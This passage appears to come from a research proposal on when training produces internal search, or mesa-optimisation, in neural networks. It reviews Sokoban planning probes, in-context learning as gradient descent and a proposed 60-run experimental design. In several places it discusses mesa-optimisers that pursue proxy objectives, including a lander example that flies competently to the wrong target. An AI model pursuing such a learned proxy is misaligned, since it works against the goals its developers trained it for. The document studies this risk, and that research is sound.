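A penalty on computation time should push the other way. Search happens at run time, so penalising run time favours heuristics that the base optimiser works out in advance. The diversity model omits this penalty, but it is easy to add. If each bit of search loses the controller $c$ bits' worth of performance, the condition becomes $f'(x) = N(1-c)$. In the first worked example, with $N = 100$, setting $c = 0.5$ halves the best $x$ from 50 to 25, and at $c = 1$ search gives no net benefit.

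The time penalty also favours mesa-optimisers that pursue a convenient proxy, because they don't have to work out each time how their options affect the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which gave people an aversion to pain instead of leaving every child to deduce that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing. A time penalty could therefore produce fewer mesa-optimisers but a larger share that pursue the wrong objective, so the experimenter needs to predict the number and the share separately.

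Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, varied the price of planning directly. At each decision their controller chose between a reactive network, which turns the observation straight into an action, and a planner with a perfect model of the environment. Acting took time and so did planning, at a set cost for each step of a plan. In five environments, one of them a simplified Sokoban, they found the following:

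- As planning became dearer, the controller planned less often, though the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed roughly the same.
- The share of reactive choices roughly tracked the share of tasks on which the reactive network had already trained. When all the tasks were familiar, the controller stopped planning.
- A little randomness in the effects of actions raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70%, mostly at the expense of long plans.

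The first two results are in the predicted directions. But Labiosa and Hanna supplied the planner, so they measured when a controller uses planning it already has, not when training builds a planner. The third result is a reason to also hold noise constant, since a curriculum that adds variety by adding noise would apply two opposed pressures at once.

### Capacity, memory, built-in search and people

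Increasing network capacity can make mesa-optimisation more or less likely. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, and Hubinger and colleagues expect more mesa-optimisers for that reason. But a smaller network has less room for memorised responses, so training favours compression more strongly. The pressure towards search should be greatest in networks that can hold a search routine but not a separate answer for every training instance. Which network sizes meet this condition depends on $N$, so it makes sense to vary size and diversity together in a grid.

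Making the task or the network larger may do little on its own to produce internal search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the next step on a path through a graph. The transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and extra parameters did not help. Those that succeeded learned a method that an experimenter might not count as internal search. Each layer extends the set of points reachable from each point in the graph, working on all points at once, and the method need not compare candidate plans at any stage.

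Memory should favour search, because a controller that can store intermediate results can spread a long computation over many steps and is less limited by what it can compute in a single pass through the network. For example, the Sokoban DRC's plans improve when it is given extra thinking steps. An experiment can vary this by either keeping or erasing the recurrent state between moves. The comparison is cleanest when the controller can see the whole board, because otherwise erasing the state also erases the controller's memory of earlier observations.

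Built-in search should reduce the pressure to learn search, since a network attached to a tree-search program has less need to search by itself. However, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that if different groups of tasks need incompatible planner settings, a sufficiently expressive learned planner beats every built-in planner that uses the same settings for all tasks. A varied curriculum could therefore leave room for learned search even beside a built-in planner.

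The other complication is that a network can learn to reproduce a planner's output. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network trained to match the move probabilities proposed by a computationally expensive tree search. Labiosa and Hanna saw something similar. They trained their reactive network on the planner's output during the run, and the controller eventually stopped calling the planner. They did not examine whether the reactive network had learned to plan internally or had only memorised the planner's answers. So the prediction for built-in search holds only if the network never trains on the planner's output.

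The presence of people in the environment is the most speculative pressure on the list. Predicting what a person will do often requires reasoning about how they pursue a goal, and a network that can do this could use the same machinery to pursue goals itself. Data that people produced, such as text, might have the same effect. In a game, an experimenter could approximate the presence or absence of people by pairing the controller with a partner that plans or one that follows a script. A planning partner also behaves in more varied ways, which raises $N$, so the scripted partner would need a comparable range of behaviour.

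### Reachability by small steps

All the pressures so far concern which algorithm scores best. Reachability is whether gradient descent can find that algorithm, and experiments on graph search show how easily it can fail to find it.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and rewarded it for writing out the path from the centre to a given tip. When the graphs had ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded, so it received no reward and had no gradient to learn from. Three more elaborate methods, designed to give denser feedback, better credit for single steps, or more varied attempts, also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh then added an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five points each, to the training set, and the model learned both sizes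 with no change to the learning algorithm.

Other easy graphs did not work. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often tried two branches of a large graph and then answered. When the branches were only two points long, it looked the answer up in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. An easy task helps if it needs the same algorithm as the hard one on a smaller scale, but it does harm if the model can solve it with a shortcut.

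*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of progress in detail. An agent explores a hidden tree, moving down to a child or up to the parent, and gets a reward only at one leaf. Training starts on trees of depth one, where the agent learns to back out of a wrong leaf and not to try the same branch twice. On trees of depth two, it learns to back out of a whole branch once it has tried everything below. Together these skills make up depth-first search, and the resulting policy also succeeds on deeper trees. The proof covers a much simplified transformer with two attention heads, one tracking the branches already tried and the other detecting failure. It shows that training on reward alone can produce a search algorithm in stages, but the agent searches by moving through the tree, so the result concerns search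 in behaviour and would not satisfy a criterion for internal search.

Feedback matters as much as the order of tasks. In ordinary next-word training on star graphs, the model is given the correct path up to each point and can usually read the next node from the list of edges. Only the first step requires looking ahead. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes learning that step as a needle-in-a-haystack problem, because the model must find an algorithm with many parts and gets no feedback on any of them. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard transformers learn the task perfectly when also trained to predict the graph's description, but fail to learn it without this extra signal. If a curriculum produces no search, the experimenter therefore can't conclude that the network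 lacked the capacity for it.

Saparov and colleagues also found that performance depended on the choice of training examples. In randomly generated graphs the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a transformer trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. The same architecture was almost perfect when trained on graphs chosen so that all distances were equally common and shortcuts didn't help. Even then, a transformer trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could handle 13 or 14 steps but not more.

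| Pressure | Setting to change | Predicted effect on internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Environment diversity | Number of instances that need different behaviour | More, perhaps only above a threshold |
| Penalty on description length | Weight penalties, weight-sharing, sparse connections | More, possibly with simpler and wrong objectives |
| Penalty on computation time | Cost of each thinking step | Less, but what remains is likelier to pursue a proxy |
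| Network capacity | Width and depth | Most at sizes that can hold a search routine but not every answer |
| Memory | Whether the recurrent state survives between moves | More with memory |
| Built-in search | Whether the controller comes with a planner | Less, unless the network trains on the planner's output |
| People to model | Planning or scripted partners, human data | More, on speculative grounds |
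| Reachability | Easier versions of the task, feedback on parts of it | More, if shortcuts fail on the easy versions |

### Objections to the case for search

Search generalises well only if the controller can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. A learned model of the environment may be too poor for that, and searching with it could then do worse than following a decent habit. The diversity model leaves out this problem because it assumes that all search is useful.

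Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, supply part of an answer. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and whose success rate is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From the choices of such an agent, one can recover the probability $p$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

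$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.24 when $n$ is 11 and 0.07 when $n$ is 101. So an agent that is competent at long, varied goals must have the predictions that search needs, though an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything. The theorem supports only one ingredient of search, because it does not establish that the agent uses its predictions to compare plans. It suggests that a curriculum should include longer goals as well as more levels.

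A second objection is that gradient descent doesn't favour short programs. Human programmers do, because their time is scarcer than the computer's, and a short program for a hard problem is often some kind of search. Gradient descent adjusts a computation whose size is fixed in advance. A modern network has plenty of parameters but can perform only a small number of steps in sequence. Replacing a policy with a search for that policy would use fewer parameters but more sequential steps, so training might well produce a large bundle of heuristics instead.

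Defenders of the compression argument reply that this objection treats search as listing whole plans and scoring each one. A capable planner breaks a problem into smaller ones and uses heuristics that depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, knowing which corridors of a maze are dead ends helps with reaching nearly every destination. One routine that accepts any goal can then solve all the sub-problems, which saves steps as well as parameters.

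The objection weakens the prediction about description length more than the one about diversity, which depends on how much training is needed, not on the length of the program. The objection is also weaker in randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. The reply is most persuasive when goals vary within one environment, so an experimenter can test it by changing the destinations while keeping the mazes fixed. A planner like the one the defenders describe might never hold two complete plans at once, which is another reason to decide beforehand whether partial plans count.

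Heuristics might also be good enough at any level of ability. The post *malign generalization without internal search* describes an agent that only recognises which situation it is in and runs the matching routine. In its example, a lunar lander is trained with a landing pad that is always red, and it fires its thrusters according to whether red ground lies to the left, to the right or below. On a moon with a red crater and a blue pad, it flies competently to the crater. Such an agent might be very capable if it had enough routines, some of which could themselves search. Its mistake would still come from the outer rules that choose the routine, and those rules do no search.

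Hubinger replied in the comments that the rules can be treated as an objective that changes with the situation, and that an agent probably needs optimisation to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he remained uncertain. The post's answer is that any program can be described as maximising something, and that this doesn't explain how the lander works. Whichever description is better, the lander, like Demski's missile, is a reason to test every controller's objectives, including those of controllers that show no internal search.

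### When reward alone makes thinking pay

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) takes another approach to the selection of thinking by adding a thought state $\tau$ to the usual reinforcement learning set-up. The agent can change $\tau$ by taking a thought action, which earns no reward and leaves the environment unchanged but takes a time step. Each time step multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

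It follows that the best possible policy never thinks. If thinking leads to a good action, a policy that takes the action at once gets the same reward sooner. Thinking can pay only while the policy is imperfect. Write $v(s, \tau)$ for the expected return from environment state $s$ and thought state $\tau$. A step of policy improvement replaces an action with a thought leading to $\tau'$ only if

$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > v(s, \tau)$$

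With $\gamma = 0.9$, the thought must raise the expected return by more than 11%. The agent must therefore already behave better in some thought states than in others, which depends on its initial policy.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the point with a corridor of ten positions and two thought states. The initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the thought state that leads towards the goal and then walks there. After four rounds it no longer switches when it is near the goal, and after ten it never switches.

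This theory and the diversity model agree that run-time computation makes up for what training has not yet tuned. But in the diversity model, extra training never reduces the best $x$, because performance has no ceiling and another bit is always useful, whereas in the theory of thinking, further improvement eventually makes thinking unnecessary. The theory of thinking also describes thought actions, which are steps the policy chooses to take, while the diversity model describes internal search, which can happen inside a single pass through the network. Hanna and Corrado's result applies most directly to controllers that can choose to pause and to language models that write out their reasoning.

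To check whether language models meet the starting condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, no model got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt included the running totals, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. Because the researchers supplied correct totals and left only the last addition to the model, the test shows that correct intermediate steps would help these models, but not that the models would produce them.

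In a second experiment, Hanna and Corrado let the agent choose its own thoughts, in the form of two signals it could emit. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that walked to one of two opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, depending on which signal it had last emitted. They then rewarded the network for visiting both corners in order. The pretrained agent learned much faster with signals than without them, and agents without pretraining learned nothing. With signals, the pretrained agent would emit the first signal, walk to the first corner, emit the second signal and walk to the other corner. The share of steps it spent on thinking fell from about 30% and levelled off at about 15%, or roughly two signals per episode. We therefore can't rely on long training to remove thinking that the best policy would do without.

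## Building the training runs: level variety, network size and the cost of thinking

No one seems to have trained controllers under deliberately varied pressures and then looked inside them for search. Researchers at DeepMind did the training half of such an experiment in 2019, and researchers at FAR.AI later varied the penalty for extra thinking. Both groups used Sokoban and the DRC network, so a full test can build directly on their work.

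### Three level counts and two networks

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels. For each number of levels, they compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. They tested every network on the same unseen levels.

Their main measure was the generalisation gap, the difference between the share of training levels a network solves and the share of test levels. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network, DRC(3,3), and 33.5 for the smaller one, DRC(1,1). We would expect the opposite if the larger network had used its extra capacity to memorise levels. The researchers found similar results in Boxworld, a game of opening coloured boxes in the right order. On Sokoban levels with seven boxes instead of the usual four, the success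 rate fell by 3.5% for the larger network and 18.5% for the smaller one.

The networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those 1,000 levels, although in supervised learning a smaller training set is normally easier to fit. Guez and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because a network can memorise a solution only after finding one. A large set contains many easy levels, and success on them prepares the network for harder ones. When the researchers removed the exploration problem by training the networks to imitate an expert, the smaller and larger networks fitted the small training sets about equally well, and the larger network still generalised better.

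Using fewer levels therefore changes two pressures at once, making it easier to memorise solutions and harder to learn anything at all. A network trained on 1,000 levels might lack a plan because it memorised solutions or because it never became good at the game. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by setting a minimum success rate on the training levels in advance and reporting the networks that miss it separately.

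The 2019 experiment measured generalisation but not internal search. Guez and colleagues treated planning as a property of behaviour with three signs: generalising to new situations, learning from little data and using extra thinking time. They did not report whether the benefit of extra thinking time depended on the number of training levels.

### What researchers have probed since

Later studies examined the internals of DRC networks of several sizes. Bush and colleagues applied their probes and interventions to DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks, and DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick. In both networks, the researchers could change the route taken by editing the network's plan. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps added 0.8% on medium-difficulty ones. DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and the same number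 of thinking steps added 5.3% on medium-difficulty ones.

DRC(9,1) also shows why an experimenter can't plan to test the same layer in every network. Probes found its plan for the boxes in layers six to eight. Edits to that plan worked much better at layer six than at layer eight, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer eight. The edits also had to be four times as strong as in DRC(3,3). If an experiment varies network size, the settings fixed before training should therefore include a rule for choosing the layer and edit strength in each network.

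Taufeeque and colleagues probed DRC(1,1) and found a plan that was good for the next few pushes but poor further ahead. The box-direction probe had an F1 score of 72.3%, compared with 86.4% on DRC(3,3). They measured the first score on medium levels and the second on hard ones, so the difference does not isolate the effect of network size.

All these networks trained on the full 900,000 levels. Apparently no one has published a study that probes networks trained on different numbers of levels, and Bush and colleagues list the role of training factors among the questions for future work. The existing probes suggest that size alone won't determine whether DRC networks plan, at least when levels are plentiful. We know least about the conditions with 1,000 and 10,000 levels.

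### One factor at a time, or all combinations

Suppose an experimenter can do 60 runs and wants to vary the number of levels (three values), the network (two) and the cost of thinking (two). One approach is to pick a baseline and change one factor at a time. This takes five conditions with 12 runs each: the baseline, two other level counts, one other network and one other cost of thinking. Another approach is to run all $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations, with five runs each.

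If results vary from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ runs is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Crossing the factors gives more precise averages than changing one at a time because every run counts towards all three comparisons. Changing one factor at a time compares 12 runs with 12, which gives a standard error of $0.41\sigma$. In the crossed design, 30 runs use each network and 30 use each cost, so the standard error for those factors is $0.26\sigma$. Each level count has 20 runs, so the standard error for comparing two of them is $0.32\sigma$.

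An average effect is misleading when the effect of one factor depends on another, as it almost certainly does here. In the 2019 experiment, the gap grew much faster for DRC(1,1) than for DRC(3,3) as the number of levels fell. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline of 900,000 levels would have missed this difference. The crossed design can detect it, although a comparison of two single combinations has only five runs on each side and a standard error of $0.63\sigma$. The crossed design is the better choice, and one-at-a-time changes are useful mainly in pilot runs.

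### Keeping everything else the same

Total training steps should be the same in every condition, so that networks with fewer levels see each one more often. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) applies this rule to language models that learn to use a search engine. It fixed training at about 700 steps and used 9,000 examples five times, 15,000 three times or 45,000 once. The best checkpoints performed about equally well, but with 9,000 or 15,000 examples, at least one training method collapsed in the second half of training. An experimenter who discards collapsed runs, or reports only the best checkpoint, could miss the main effect of variety.

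To be comparable, training runs need to match in network updates as well as steps. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares short and long training on ProcGen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels. The longer runs had 25 million steps instead of 8 million, but they also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. Their networks therefore received only about 381 updates, compared with 1,953 in the shorter runs. The paper rightly treats this as a comparison of two configurations, which can't isolate the effect of training length.

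The same study shows why each result should be compared with random play. In heist, one of the games, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Random play scored 3.15 on the unseen levels, so the agents had learned nothing measurable that transferred. The generalisation gap alone would not have shown this. The gap also shrank from 3.94 to 2.62 when the agents always took the most likely action instead of sampling from their policy. Every network in a curriculum experiment should therefore be tested on the same levels with the same action rule, alongside a random policy and an untrained network.

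The training levels need the same care, because one set of 1,000 may happen to be harder than another. A sensible approach is to draw five sets of 10,000 levels from the full 900,000, take 1,000 levels from each, and assign each random seed one set of 10,000 and its subset of 1,000. Seed 1 then uses the same levels with both networks and both thinking costs, so an unlucky draw affects them all equally.

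Seeds also set the initial weights, which matter a good deal here. Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced the 2019 learning curves for DRC(3,3), but their DRC(1,1) runs oscillated and varied widely across five seeds. Five seeds per condition are enough to detect a large effect. If the condition made no difference and five of the ten networks across two conditions had plans, the chance that all five would be in one named condition is 1 in 252. If only three networks had plans, the chance that all three would be in that condition is 1 in 12, which is too high to conclude much from a three-to-none split.

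### Sorting levels by what a network can solve

The experimenter also needs levels on which planning should pay and levels on which it should not. Guez and colleagues made the medium and hard Boxoban sets by using trained networks as filters:

1. They trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased at every step, until it solved about 95% of ordinary levels.
2. They generated new levels and gave this network ten attempts at each. Levels it never solved became the medium set.
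3. They trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of ordinary and medium levels until it solved about 85%.
4. They ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times. These became the hard set.

The first filter is particularly well suited to testing planning. A network with one layer, one tick and no memory can do very little planning within a move and can't carry a plan from one move to the next. The levels it fails should therefore reward controllers that can plan, although some will be hard for other reasons.

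The method takes a lot of compute. The filter solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so at most about 5% of new ones could pass, and the 500,000 levels in the medium training and test sets required at least 10 million candidates. With only ten attempts per level, chance also affects which levels pass. If the filter solves a level with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the level passes with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 60% for $p = 0.05$, 11% for $p = 0.2$ and 0.1% for $p = 0.5$.

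A new experiment should not filter levels using one of the networks under test or a closely related one. The hard set consists of levels that one particular DRC(3,3) network failed to solve. Other DRC(3,3) networks may share its weaknesses, so a comparison on those levels could understate their advantage over DRC(1,1). Filtering with a different architecture, or with several, would reduce this bias.

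The experimenter can also reverse the first filter and keep only levels that the memoryless network solves every time. Simple responses are enough to solve these levels, so a controller should gain little reward by planning. Requiring ten successes in a row is too lenient, because 35% of levels with a 90% success rate would pass. Requiring 50 cuts that to 0.5%. A controller might still learn to plan if that is the easiest thing for a DRC to learn, and the experimenter can find that out only by including this condition.

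### What a cheaper "do nothing" action did

The FAR.AI network sometimes walks in circles early in a level, and its plan improves as it does. Taufeeque and colleagues asked whether training had produced this behaviour because it gives the network more time to plan. The original network could not stand still, so they retrained DRC(3,3) with a "do nothing" action. The penalty for a move stayed at 0.1, and the penalty for doing nothing was set to 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained each version for 800 million steps with three seeds.

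As the penalty for standing still fell, the networks stood still more often. The total number of steps they spent either walking in circles or standing still stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so they had replaced one way of waiting with another that carried a smaller penalty. If the circles had been navigation errors, changing the penalty for standing still should not have affected them. In a related test on the original network, the researchers replaced each circle it was about to walk with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as it had after walking the circle, for 30 steps or more. A small share of the circles may still be accidental.

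So reinforcement learning can produce a controller that gives up reward to gain computing time. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether a lower penalty for thinking leads to more search. Halving the penalty for waiting did not increase the amount of waiting, and the researchers reported the retrained networks' behaviour and success rates but did not probe their plans. The networks solved between about 60% and 70% of medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call these rates similar, but the difference would matter in a comparison between training conditions.

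Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 also reduced the loss from waiting by less than half, because waiting delays future rewards, which are discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step. The median ordinary level takes 30 steps to solve, so at the start the bonus of 10 for finishing is worth $10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0$. Waiting one step reduces that by 3%, or 0.12. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the full loss per step of waiting fell from about 0.22 to 0.17, which is less than a quarter. This may partly explain why the total stayed flat.

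### Setting a price for thinking

Widening the range of penalties creates other problems. If the penalty for doing nothing is larger than the penalty for moving, the controller can walk in circles while it thinks, so the effective penalty for thinking can't exceed the penalty for moving. If the penalty for doing nothing is much smaller, the controller has a reason to stand still that is unrelated to thinking. Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards from their theory because an agent that expects only penalties can put them off by "thinking" forever. An untrained Sokoban controller is in almost this position, because it is penalised for every move and hardly ever finishes a level.

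The problem also appears in trained networks. A DRC that has made a level unsolvable moves in cycles until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded cycles that occur after the network places its last box, because the count would otherwise depend mostly on the time limit.

A cleaner option is to remove the penalty for each step and use the discount to control how much thinking reduces the return. Hanna and Corrado suggest that if a thought takes $1/k$ as long as an action, its discount factor could be $\gamma^{1/k}$. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and $k = 10$, each step of doing nothing reduces the expected return by about 0.3%. In the condition that discourages thinking more, doing nothing has the same discount as a move and reduces the expected return by 3%, ten times as much. In both conditions, walking in circles never loses less return than standing still, and a controller that expects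 no reward gains nothing by standing still.

The change needs a pilot run to confirm that DRC(3,3) still learns Sokoban without a step penalty. Steps on which the agent does nothing should have a separate limit, because counting them towards the episode's move limit would add a hidden penalty. They should still count towards total training steps, so that all networks receive the same number of updates.

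The penalty applies only to computation beyond what the network performs before every move. DRC(3,3) performs nine layers of computation per move without penalty and DRC(1,1) performs one, so the penalty for waiting should matter more for the smaller network.

### A design with 60 runs

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training levels | 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 |
| Network | DRC(1,1) or DRC(3,3) |
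| Cost of doing nothing | 0.3% or 3% of the expected return per step |
| Seeds | Five, each with its own nested sets of levels |

The three level counts match those of the 2019 experiment and fall on both sides of what the networks could memorise. A move has four possible directions, so it takes two bits to record, and a plain list of 30-move solutions takes 60 bits per level. The list takes 60,000 bits for 1,000 levels, 600,000 for 10,000 and 54 million for 900,000. At 32 bits each, the 1.29 million parameters of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) hold about 41 million bits, so the network could not store the longest list even if it used every bit. These counts leave a wide gap between 10,000 and 900,000. If planning appears in that gap, a second round of runs will have to find the threshold.

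Training each network for 500 million steps seems reasonable. In Taufeeque and colleagues' runs, the benefit from thinking steps grew mostly in the first 70 million training steps and levelled off or began to decline after about 200 million. At 500 million, DRC(3,3) solved 97.9% of ordinary test levels and 66.6% of medium ones. If an episode lasts 40 steps on average, each network plays 12.5 million episodes, which is about 14 visits to each level in a set of 900,000, 1,250 in a set of 10,000 and 12,500 in a set of 1,000. The 60 runs total 30 billion steps, 15 times as many as FAR.AI's released network was trained for.

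Ten more runs train both networks, with five seeds each, on 900,000 levels from the reversed filter, with the higher penalty for waiting. Search should not be worthwhile under these conditions. Every network then goes through the same probes, interventions and thinking-step tests on the same ordinary, medium and hard levels.

The number of levels is only one measure of variety. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which an agent combines objects to make a target object. They could vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe separately. They ran ten seeds of their main algorithm. More variety of any kind helped agents start well on new tasks, but only more recipe structures helped them retain old ones. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can reuse the same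 order of sub-tasks on a new map, whereas a new recipe needs a new order.

*Witness* (2026), a study of puzzle games, reports that gains on a fixed set of levels carried over to unseen levels with the same rules, and its researchers varied the rules instead. Adding more levels with the same rules would hardly raise $N$ in the diversity model. Sokoban is a better case than most, because a different arrangement of boxes often needs a different order of pushes. The number of boxes, the size of the board and the rules should stay the same throughout.

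### Predictions for each factor

Training on more levels should make internal plans more common. At 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) has a gap of 6.5 points, which suggests that this large network has already learned something general, so the main increase in its internal plans should come between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. DRC(1,1) has a gap of 33.5 points, so its main increase should come between 10,000 and 900,000 levels.

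The larger network should plan more often, with the biggest difference at 10,000 levels. Comparing the two networks is a poor test of the argument that a network with less room for memorised answers is under more pressure to search. DRC(3,3) has only 30% more parameters than DRC(1,1) but performs about three times as much computation, so any difference between them is more likely to come from computation. To check, an experimenter could add ten runs of DRC(3,1) at 10,000 levels, with both thinking costs. DRC(3,1) has the same number of parameters as DRC(3,3) but runs through its layers once per move instead of three times.

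With a lower penalty for thinking, the networks should wait more before the first push and have longer, more accurate plans by then. This is the least certain of the three predictions, because the FAR.AI networks did not wait more when the penalty fell. The effect should be larger for DRC(1,1), and for both networks it should be larger on medium levels than on ordinary ones.

With two thinking costs and five seeds, ten networks share each combination of size and level count. A prediction written down before training might give a range for how many of the ten will have a plan that passes the causal test:

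| Network | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels | 900,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 0–2 | 2–5 | 7–10 |
| DRC(3,3) | 0–4 | 7–10 | 10 |

These ranges are guesses based on the 2019 gaps and the later probes. The prediction in the bottom-right cell is the safest, since researchers have found plans in several networks trained in nearly this way. If fewer than ten networks pass there, the new reward scheme and the measurements are the first things to suspect. In the condition where search should not be worthwhile, at most two of the five networks of each size should pass, and thinking steps should bring no gain.

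## Varying task diversity to switch on learning within an episode

Experimenters have tested how the size of the training set affects one kind of run-time computation, learning within an episode, but they have not yet done the same for internal plans. A network can learn from what it observes during an episode even after its weights stop changing. Whether training produces this ability depends heavily on how many different tasks the network trains on.

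### Learning with frozen weights

The clearest case among controllers involves bandit problems. A bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with different, unknown payout probabilities. The player has a limited number of pulls and must divide them between finding the best arm and using it. In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many bandits, with new payout probabilities in each episode. At every step the network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. It could still explore a new bandit and settle on the better arm with its weights frozen, so it must have been storing what it learned in its activations. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow algorithm that adjusts weights over many episodes produces a fast one that works within one.

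The fast algorithm can be simple. If all payout probabilities are equally likely beforehand and an arm has paid out $w$ times in $n$ pulls, its expected payout is $(w+1)/(n+2)$. The network needs two tallies per arm and some rule for when to stop exploring. A network trained on one fixed bandit would need neither, since it could always pull the same arm.

Transformers have a similar ability, called in-context learning. A transformer processes its input using attention, which lets each position draw information from earlier positions according to its relevance. If the input contains worked examples of a task, the transformer can often solve the next case without any change to its weights.

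### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, asked what algorithm does this learning. They trained transformers to predict the next observation in sequences from simulated physical systems. In the simplest systems, a hidden matrix turns each observation $s_t$ into the next one, and the transformer has to work out the matrix from the sequence so far. A statistician would choose the matrix $\Phi$ that minimises the squared error on past observations:

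$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

Von Oswald and colleagues call this the mesa-objective. One step of gradient descent on it, starting from $\Phi = 0$ with step size $\eta$, gives the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}^\top s_t)$$

The formula weights the observation that followed each earlier one by how similar that earlier one is to the current one, then adds up the results. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can compute this sum exactly. For example, in the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before. The sum is $(4 \times 8 + 2 \times 4) \times 2 = 80$, so multiplying it by a step size of 1/80 gives the correct prediction, 1. But the right step size depends on the sequence (here it is 1 divided by $8^2 + 4^2$), and a single layer has one step size fixed in its weights. A deeper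 network can improve on this by first rescaling its inputs, which is called preconditioning.

The researchers looked for each part of this process in trained networks:

1. Each position has to hold both an observation and the one before it, or there are no input-output pairs to fit. Linear probes could read the previous observation from the first layer's output at the current position almost perfectly.
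2. In a network with one layer of linear attention, the trained weights nearly matched those that the theory prescribes, and the network's error matched that of one gradient step.
3. In deeper networks, one set of probes tried to read the next observation from each layer. They did better in later layers and with more context, as they should if each layer improves the fit.
4. A second set of probes tried to read the rescaled input $(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$, where $S_{t-1}$ holds the past observations and $\lambda$ controls the amount of smoothing. These also improved with depth and context.

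The last two results held for standard transformers with seven layers. As the context grew longer, the prediction error of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell, almost exactly matching the error of the theoretical algorithm after three and seven steps respectively. The match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers.

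The evidence is still much stronger for one layer than for seven. We would expect probes to improve with depth under any method that approaches the answer gradually. Equal errors don't establish equal algorithms either, as the post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out about the same group's earlier paper on regression. That paper compared how the transformer's output and the output of gradient descent respond to small changes in the input. The two agreed completely for one layer of linear attention but not for standard attention, and deeper linear networks matched only a modified form of gradient descent with an extra tuned parameter. The post also argues that the one-layer match is less surprising than it looks, because a gradient step for a linear model is a simple linear operation.

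The later paper answers part of this criticism. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced a standard attention layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, the network's error hardly changed, provided that the observations had enough dimensions and the replaced layer was not the first. They also gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, which were not in the training data, and the error fell as the number of examples grew. However, the networks paired every item with its successor, so they mistakenly treated each answer as a predictor of the next, unrelated question. This temporarily raised the error after the first few examples, as it did in a least-squares fit with the same faulty pairing.

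### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients, $\mathbf{w}$. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with a random input $\mathbf{x}$ and a noisy output $y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$, and had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random before training and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested it on both the training tasks and new ones.

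The experiment is so informative because the best algorithm for each kind of test is known:

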